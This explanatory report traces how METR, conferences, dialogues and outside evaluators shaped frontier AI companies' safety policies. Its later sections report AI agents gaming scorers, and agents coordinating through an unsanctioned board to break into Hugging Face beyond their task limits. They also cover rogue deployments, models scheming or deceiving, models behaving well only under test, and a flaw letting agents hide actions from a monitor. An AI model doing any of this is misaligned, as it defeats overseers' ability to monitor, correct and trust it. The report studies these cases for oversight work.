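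Anthropic kept METR's central idea and organised it into a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised not to deploy a Level 3 model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It also promised to define Level 4 before reaching Level 3.

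The policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards for a level were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company's board approved the policy and had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the norm had already reached the second level of adoption, written policy, on the day the policy was published. Adopting it placed little burden on the company at first, since Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of its Claude models.

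Governments were pushing in the same direction. Anthropic noted that its Level 2 measures overlapped with its commitments to the White House and that the policy followed emerging government proposals. The British government was promoting what it called responsible capability scaling before its AI summit that November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive also cited the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of measuring its risks as reasons for the policy.

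These pressures explain why a company would want some policy in 2023, but not why Anthropic's had so much in common with METR's. The company's own acknowledgement is good evidence on that point. However, Anthropic was unusually receptive. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* lists Christiano among the company's first trustees, so the main designer of the framework also sat on the body that Anthropic's board had to consult before changing the policy.

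### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Seoul

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, it would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower. OpenAI kept METR's link between test results and permission to proceed, but used a separate rating for each area instead of Anthropic's single scale.

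Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and matched them with measures to protect the model's weights and limit misuse. If a model reached a warning threshold too soon, the company could put work on hold or take further precautions, which was a looser rule than Anthropic's.

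METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and the first two did. The policies that followed Anthropic's are harder to credit to METR. By the end of 2023, OpenAI could copy Anthropic directly, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind used the government's phrase, "responsible capability scaling", to describe the discussion it was joining. METR may have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but mostly through Anthropic and the British government, which had taken up the idea.

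At the Seoul summit, held in the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, many companies beyond the first three adopted the idea. The signatories agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model above that threshold. This was similar to METR's pause, except that each company could set its own threshold.

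*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already compared company policy with the British guidance and tentatively proposed basing the levels on numerical estimates of risk, with the threshold for Level 3 a hundred times lower than that for Level 4. Anthropic had defined its levels in words, which left the company more room to judge whether a model had reached one.

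METR, which proposed the norm, reported in 2025 that it was still helping companies develop these policies, and it also evaluates their models. It knows more than most about what companies can realistically promise, but it may find it awkward to tell a company it has advised that the resulting policy is too weak.

### From company policy to California law

METR had presented voluntary policies as practice for later rules. Its 2023 page cited a California state senator's press release among the early discussions of responsible scaling, so the idea was circulating in the state's politics almost from the start. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

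Since January 2026, the law has required developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish and follow a safety framework if they earn more than $500 million a year. In it, they must explain how they identify catastrophic capabilities, reduce the risk, secure their model weights and use outside assessors. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

The law plainly resembles the companies' own documents, but METR's proposal was only one of its sources. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and their report favoured transparency. Encode co-sponsored the new bill. Lawmakers also had an easier task once the largest companies had published policies, because those companies could hardly object that such documents were impossible to write.

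The law leaves the content of the frameworks to developers, who choose the thresholds and need not promise a pause. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before 2026, a company that ignored its policy risked its reputation. It now also risks a fine, which gives it a reason both to follow the policy and to promise less in it.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

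For more than two years Anthropic kept the central promise. The October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company also put parts of the policy into practice, which is the third level of adoption. In May 2025 it applied its Level 3 safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But the safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to choose between following the policy and launching the model.

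Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic would publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose.

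Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the company would help no one by stopping training models while others went ahead. The argument is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the advanced models they need for safety research.

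Painter, whom METR had thanked in 2023 for help with the original proposal, read a draft of the new version. He told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

Critics also argue that a pledge gives little protection if it lapses when rivals are close behind. Rivals are most likely to be close when the technology is moving fast, which is also when a pause is most likely to be needed. Version 3.0 makes a rival's position part of the ordinary rule, whereas METR's 2023 exception for the same problem treated continuing development as an emergency measure. A company would have had to exhaust the alternatives first and then declare that its own systems posed an immediate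 risk of catastrophe.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed for competitors' behavior in their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 revision let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the change publicly. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies that had taken up METR's tests and thresholds with some enthusiasm were thus far more reluctant to commit to stopping while a rival continued.

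Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the text, because outsiders can now see what it no longer promises. A company that wanted only to appear safe could have kept the pledge and found reasons never to apply it, which would have been decoupling. But the pledge to pause did not reach the fourth level of adoption, because Anthropic gave it up when keeping it looked likely to require sacrifices. Testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing a policy have lasted better, and both require much less sacrifice.

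### Keeping models' written reasoning readable

A second proposal concerns the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, known as a chain of thought. People or other programs can read it for signs that a model intends something its developers would not want. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this was a valuable but fragile opportunity, because changes in how companies build and train models could make the written reasoning less informative. They wanted developers to measure how well this reasoning can be monitored, publish the results for each new model, and consider them when making decisions about training and release.

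When the paper appeared, Tomek Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Their co-authors came from METR, Redwood Research, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, were also co-authors, and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic was among the experts who endorsed it. They supported the paper as individuals and did not commit their companies to a policy. The norm was therefore at the first level of adoption, a public statement, though with unusually senior backing.

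Open Philanthropy had already encouraged research on written reasoning in early 2025, when its request for proposals included two areas on the subject, one of them among its favourites. Outside groups tested the idea after the paper appeared. That autumn, METR reported that monitors with access to a model's reasoning were highly effective when the model needed to reason to complete its task.

But OpenAI had reached a similar view before the paper. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, the company wrote that the chain of thought might allow it to monitor a model, but only if it did not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users. In March 2025 its researchers advised other developers against strong training pressure on the reasoning. The practice therefore began inside OpenAI at least ten months before outsiders and insiders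 jointly recommended protecting it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to treat the reasoning differently from ordinary output, since it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw version from users.

The paper is more likely to have influenced what OpenAI measured. In December 2025, five months after it appeared, the company published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, with 13 evaluations for tracking monitorability, which was close to what Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had requested. But OpenAI researchers had co-written the earlier paper, so the company may already have been planning the work, and the paper may have served more to announce a shared programme than to persuade anyone.

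In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The report is good evidence that the company was following the norm of measuring and disclosing monitorability, since the result was unwelcome and outsiders could hardly have obtained it themselves. It does not prove that OpenAI broke its own training rule, which covers what the company rewards during training, because a model's reasoning can become harder to monitor for other reasons.

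Preserving monitorability is a more demanding norm than reporting on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues wanted companies to use the measurements when deciding whether and how to release a model. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers the same month. Internal records could show whether anyone proposed delaying the launch or retraining the model because of the result, and who had the authority to decide.

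## Meetings and personal ties between outsiders and company leaders

People at outside groups and rival companies jointly wrote the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Such cooperation is easier among people who already know one another. For more than a decade, donors and nonprofits have encouraged it through conferences, private dialogues and personal ties that connect outside experts with company leaders and senior researchers.

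Meetings can do more than give executives good arguments, which a paper can also do. People who argue for several days often end up using the same words for the same risks, and they would struggle to draft a joint statement otherwise. A worry also becomes more respectable when prominent people admit to it in front of their peers. Finally, meetings let rivals see each other agree, which matters because a chief executive may be willing to spend more on safety only if competitors will too. Hearing competitors say so in private is better evidence of their views than a press release, though it is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure.

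Such meetings can create an epistemic community, which the political scientist Peter Haas defined in 1992 as a network of experts with an "authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" in their field. Its members agree about what causes what, what matters, what counts as good evidence, and what policy they want. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers, using five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross that make such a community persuasive: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts can reach decision-makers; the field has respected data and goals that fit existing institutions; the experts arrive early; and they are more credible and united than their opponents. A conference can help most with access to decision-makers and unity among the experts.

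### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The conference aimed to find research that would increase AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls (Galef 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). According to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge helped organise it, and Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, paid for it.

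The Future of Life Institute (2015) listed Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft on the organising committee for the Future of AI conference. All three of DeepMind's founders attended, as did Elon Musk. *Slides online from The Future of AI* recounts that the organisers kept the conference private until it was over. They used Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

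Two results followed within weeks: an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and a $10 million donation from Musk for research grants. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute.

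Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 projects received about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1.186 million of this because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It valued the competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field. But it noted that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and that cutting-edge topics such as deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models, were somewhat under-represented among the winners.

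MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called the conference the turning point in attitudes to AI risk. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about advanced AI for years, and one of its researchers won a grant. The Future of Humanity Institute also welcomed the greater acceptance of work it had long promoted. Both organizations had reason to view the event favorably, but thousands of signatures from AI researchers support the claim that the concern became more respectable.

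The conference probably changed the minds of few of the most powerful people there. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, as CSER (2015) noted when it announced his donation, and Hassabis and Legg helped plan the meeting, so they probably already took its subject seriously. The conference gave people who were already worried a common research agenda and a public way to support it.

The conference's clearest effect was on the funder Open Philanthropy. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, says in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that it paused its inquiry into AI risk to attend a conference on the subject, evidently this one. By March 2015 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority. It had Dario Amodei, then its technical adviser, help review the grant applications, and two years later it took a seat on OpenAI's board.

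A direct effect on company rules is harder to find. The early accounts from the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute list the letter and the grants as results but mention no policy change at DeepMind or Microsoft. Belfield lists several bodies that appeared over the next three years, including OpenAI, DeepMind's ethics unit and the Partnership on AI, a forum where companies and nonprofits discuss good practice. He does not trace any of them to a conversation in Puerto Rico.

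OpenAI has the closest personal links to the Future of Life Institute. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, who had spoken that June at an institute dinner alongside Russell and Tallinn, according to the institute's *2015 A Year in Review*. If these meetings helped bring about OpenAI, they also helped create a competitor to DeepMind. Anthony Aguirre, a leader of the institute who attended the Puerto Rico meeting, remembered the mood there as collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*.

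### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference at Asilomar, in California. Participants discussed and voted on a list of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of voters supported. Several thousand AI researchers later signed them. One principle is that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute ran a second, smaller round of research grants in 2018.

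Belfield points out that over a dozen other groups published sets of principles after Asilomar. This suggests Asilomar helped make such statements normal, but it does not show that anyone's work changed. The Asilomar principles included no tests or deadlines and named nobody to check whether signatories followed them, so they remained at the first level of adoption.

The warning about a competitive race in OpenAI's charter, which came 15 months after the Asilomar conference, is the most plausible sign of the conference's influence in a company document. But OpenAI's staff already had that worry, and Karnofsky was on the board by then, so nobody can tell how much Asilomar contributed.

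### What employees could do that conferences could not

Belfield claims that activism by AI researchers had changed corporate strategy by 2020. His best example is a protest by employees rather than a conference. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles.

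The order of events and the short gap make this much better evidence of influence than anything that followed Puerto Rico or Asilomar. The employees could also threaten to quit, which an outside expert at a conference cannot do. Belfield quotes Hassabis saying that researchers should "vote with their feet" because companies could not find enough of them.

Belfield's evidence for the conferences' effect is mostly signatures, new research centres and published principles. These show that a community had formed, but not that it had changed a company's conduct. Belfield worked at CSER, which had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, and the interviewees he thanks are activists and diplomats, not executives. He nonetheless expected outsiders' influence to shrink as the terms of debate settled, and doubted that a much larger workforce would stay as united as one whose members had all attended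 the same small conferences.

Meetings and employee pressure can work together. Employees need to agree on a concern before they can press it, and conferences, joint papers and research fellowships spread the ideas they use. But two anonymous Google employees who circulated a letter against the company's secret plan for a censored search engine for China warned that protesting against each bad project in turn was unsustainable.

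### Dialogues with Chinese scientists and developers

Western safety researchers have fewer personal ties to Chinese developers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of small private meetings meant to build such ties. Yoshua Bengio and Russell convened the first, in England in October 2023, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

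Participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Two months later, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to join the Seoul commitments.

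The timing suggests that these contacts may have influenced Zhipu's decision to sign, but two governments had organised the Seoul summit, and a company that wanted foreign customers had its own reasons to attend. Signing also did not lead quickly to a written policy. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhipu was one of three Chinese signatories that had still not published a safety framework in 2025.

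Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety, works with Chinese institutions between such meetings. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. Concordia AI's influence is plain because it helped write the document. But the laboratory is a research institution under less commercial pressure than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

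Chinese regulators also wanted many of the same things. Rules that took effect in August 2023, before the first dialogue, required security assessments for many public generative AI services. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to set up safety teams and have people attack their models to find flaws. The industry alliance behind those promises has close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The companies would probably have had safety teams and some testing even without the dialogues.

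The dialogues are a more likely source of the specific dangers that some Chinese frameworks now cover. The 2023 rules mainly covered the content models produce, whereas the Shanghai framework also covers biological weapons and loss of control over AI. But a government-backed framework published in September 2024 had also raised possible loss of control. Scientists in the dialogues may have influenced officials, who then influenced companies, or officials may have reached the same view independently. The phrase "red lines" isn't enough to show which happened, because Chinese officials use it for many kinds of rule.

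Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and China nominated a member of the report's expert panel. But none of the 18 named industry reviewers is a Chinese developer, which suggests that these ties are stronger among scientists and officials than with the companies that build the models.

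### Insiders speak publicly in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatories at launch. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They turned to the government because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

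Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement's signatories included Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that people should heed such strong agreement among bitter rivals as a warning.

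Senior signatures also made it safer for junior employees to sign, though evidently not safe enough for everyone. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir made on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Support for the open letter varied by company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. A shared commitment to slow down would be most fragile if it left out the companies least worried about the risks.

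The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. They could sign the same text because its only request was for the ability to slow down.

Outsiders' influence on the letter is hard to establish. A week before it, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. Sam Altman said afterwards that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had argued in June for tools to pace development. Mowshowitz had for some time urged people to distinguish between preparing to slow down and slowing down, but there is no public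 evidence that the letter's drafters took the idea from him. The breach and Anthropic's own research are enough to explain much of the letter's timing.

In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examined in more detail what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Twenty-two people from companies, universities and nonprofits wrote it. They included Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent academic researchers in the field. Horvitz, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference 11 years earlier, was also a co-author. Dawn Song is listed as a Berkeley professor on the paper and as a vice-president at Meta among the July signatories, which shows how blurred the line between outsider and insider can be.

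The paper gives people at rival companies a common definition and a common measure. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration driven by AI that compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether it happens through better software alone depends partly on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI means more research labour, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty. It gradually slows if r is below 1 and continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1.

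Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and that computing shortages or tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress. A better estimate requires figures that only the companies have, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

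Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Some developers publish figures on automation voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues call the coverage incomplete and uneven. They also suggest that outside evaluators might test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives pledged that same month to accept evaluators working inside their companies.

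Alan Chan co-wrote a paper on measuring this automation in March, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements in September. This sequence is consistent with outside influence, but Anthropic had already published figures in June on how much of its code AI wrote, and companies need such figures for their own planning. Pachocki's and Clark's names on the September paper show that senior people accept the case for disclosure, but they don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to disclosing anything.

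### The Pugwash precedent

The best-documented case of private talks changing what powerful organisations did comes from the Cold War. In 1957 scientists from both sides met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings continued for decades. The scientists hoped to persuade governments rather than companies.

In the 1960s, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Soviet leaders found this strange at first. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were not the cause of the arms race. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

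Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), credited an epistemic community of American scientists and strategists with first winning over its own government and then helping to spread the idea of arms control to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want limits on both sides, because missile defences were expensive and unreliable and the United States had begun building its own. Pugwash better explains how Soviet officials came to understand the argument than why they finally accepted it.

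Matthew Evangelista's account of Soviet nuclear testing in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) shows the importance of a receptive leader. Earlier Soviet leaders had been deeply suspicious of foreign monitors. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and the next year he let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Such sensors could help detect secret tests. The scientists reached Gorbachev through Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him and knew American arms-control experts personally.

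Evangelista argues that the centralised Soviet system gave outsiders little access to policymakers, but an outsider who reached the leader could change policy quickly. When Gorbachev later opened up the system, outsiders found more people to talk to, but his opponents could also organise against him. Western scientists had made similar arguments for years under less receptive leaders.

Private talks seem to work best when outsiders bring a workable proposal to a sympathetic leader, and meeting unsympathetic leaders may achieve little. Anthropic adopted METR's framework quickly because its leaders already shared METR's concerns. The Puerto Rico conference depended on Hassabis and Musk being interested before they arrived.

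The test ban also shows the limits of what one receptive leader can do alone. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 because the United States had not stopped. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause for much the same reason. An AI company's chief executive also risks losing investors and staff to a rival, a problem Gorbachev did not face.

### Co-opted guests and absent critics

Critics of private contact between outsiders and company leaders argue that it changes the outsiders more than the companies. Guests who want to be invited back have a reason to soften what they say, and friendship makes public criticism awkward. Organisers also choose who gets heard, and may never invite people who study discrimination, working conditions or military uses of AI. On this view, the companies gain a reputation for listening while engaging with critics they find comfortable.

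Some of the evidence supports this. When Open Philanthropy funded the 2015 grants, it listed "counterproductive regulation" as one of the risks of drawing attention to AI safety, a concern that companies share. Nate Soares of MIRI saw signs of softening in "Pacing the Frontier", complaining that the phrase "address emerging risks" let the public imagine manageable security problems when some signatories meant that AI might wipe out humanity.

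Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because a blunter letter would have lost important signatories. The 2015 grants also paid for work on autonomous weapons and AI's economic effects, so they were broader than the objection implies. Critics can organise without an invitation, as the founders of the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League did.

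The defence is stronger for a public letter than for a private meeting. Anyone can read the letter and see what its drafters left out, as Soares did. After a private meeting, outsiders can't tell whether a guest pressed a hard question or dropped it. The Puerto Rico organisers partly addressed this by publishing the list of participants and many of the slides. If organisers also published guests' proposals to companies and the companies' answers, absent critics could judge whether the guests had asked for enough.

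## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can learn things about a company's models that guests at a private meeting cannot, because the company lets them test a model or read records of its behaviour. They then write up what they find. In exchange for this access, the company usually gets some say over the tests and over what the public reads. During 2026, evaluators and developers bargained over how much say developers should have.

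### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with the developer and the evaluators agreeing on which models the evaluators may use, whether they can see the models' raw reasoning, which internal documents they get, and how long they have. Some evaluators have had no access before a release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. Extra time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong, but it can delay a launch.

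Access matters more as models get better at recognising when they are in a test. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model capable of deception might behave well in tests but differently in use. Apollo asked for deeper access, including to the models' inner workings.

Developers want to protect trade secrets, and outside evaluators want to keep some test questions private because a developer that had seen them could train a model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation works only if it protects both sides' secrets.

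After testing, the evaluators usually send the company a draft of their report. Company staff check it for confidential details, the evaluators revise and publish it, and the company decides what to do about the problems the evaluators found.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, followed the older version of this process. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, another version called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims.

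METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider either number robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

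OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve METR's post. METR said both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidentiality, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

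METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and so would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether the model had become safer or had learned to avoid detection. Better publication terms would not solve this problem. METR thought that no ordinary test before release could settle the question either, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

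### Better terms from four companies

METR had already obtained better terms for another project, its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between mid-February and mid-March, and whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

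METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide whether their own non-public information appeared in the public report, but they had no other right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. The assessment was tied to a period of time rather than a product launch, so no release had to wait for METR to finish.

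The companies still had a good deal of control. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR openly said it had accepted these terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers could learn little from the report about which of the four was the most careful, although such a comparison might have put more pressure on the others.

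The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation came out a month later, and its text again needed OpenAI's approval. The better terms were therefore not yet the norm at OpenAI, even for an evaluator that had just worked under them.

### Findings that led to changes

The clearest case of a finding that changed a safeguard comes from an exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building.

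CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The flaws were almost certainly real, since OpenAI had little reason to invent problems with its own monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

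Government evaluators have had similar results. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's work with the American and British institutes led to security improvements, including stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Both arrangements were voluntary, but a company may respond faster to a government institute than to a nonprofit.

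Other findings have led to research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming that the company developed with Apollo. The researchers found behaviour consistent with scheming in models from several developers, then tried an early training method to reduce it. This shows that Apollo influenced OpenAI's research agenda, but not that OpenAI changed how it trains the models it sells.

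Findings have affected releases much less often. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic said it had since fixed an underlying problem, and released a later version. Apollo's advice may have mattered, but Anthropic had its own reasons not to release an unfinished model that behaved badly.

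Companies seem most willing to act on security flaws. These flaws are specific, engineers can often fix them quickly, and the company would want them fixed no matter who found them. If an evaluator recommended training a model differently or releasing it months later, following that advice would cost the company much more.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had taken part in the breach. The following week, The Decoder reported, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. On 29 July METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

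The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They published their results on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) listed seven questions that OpenAI had agreed they could answer. Six closely resembled questions in an earlier METR post on how such an investigation should work. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

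This is good documentary evidence that METR influenced OpenAI's response. But the agreement left out other topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but say much less about what the company should change.

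The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside the limits of their task. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than to steal the answers. The investigators thought, in answer to OpenAI's own question, that the test had contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the permitted way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

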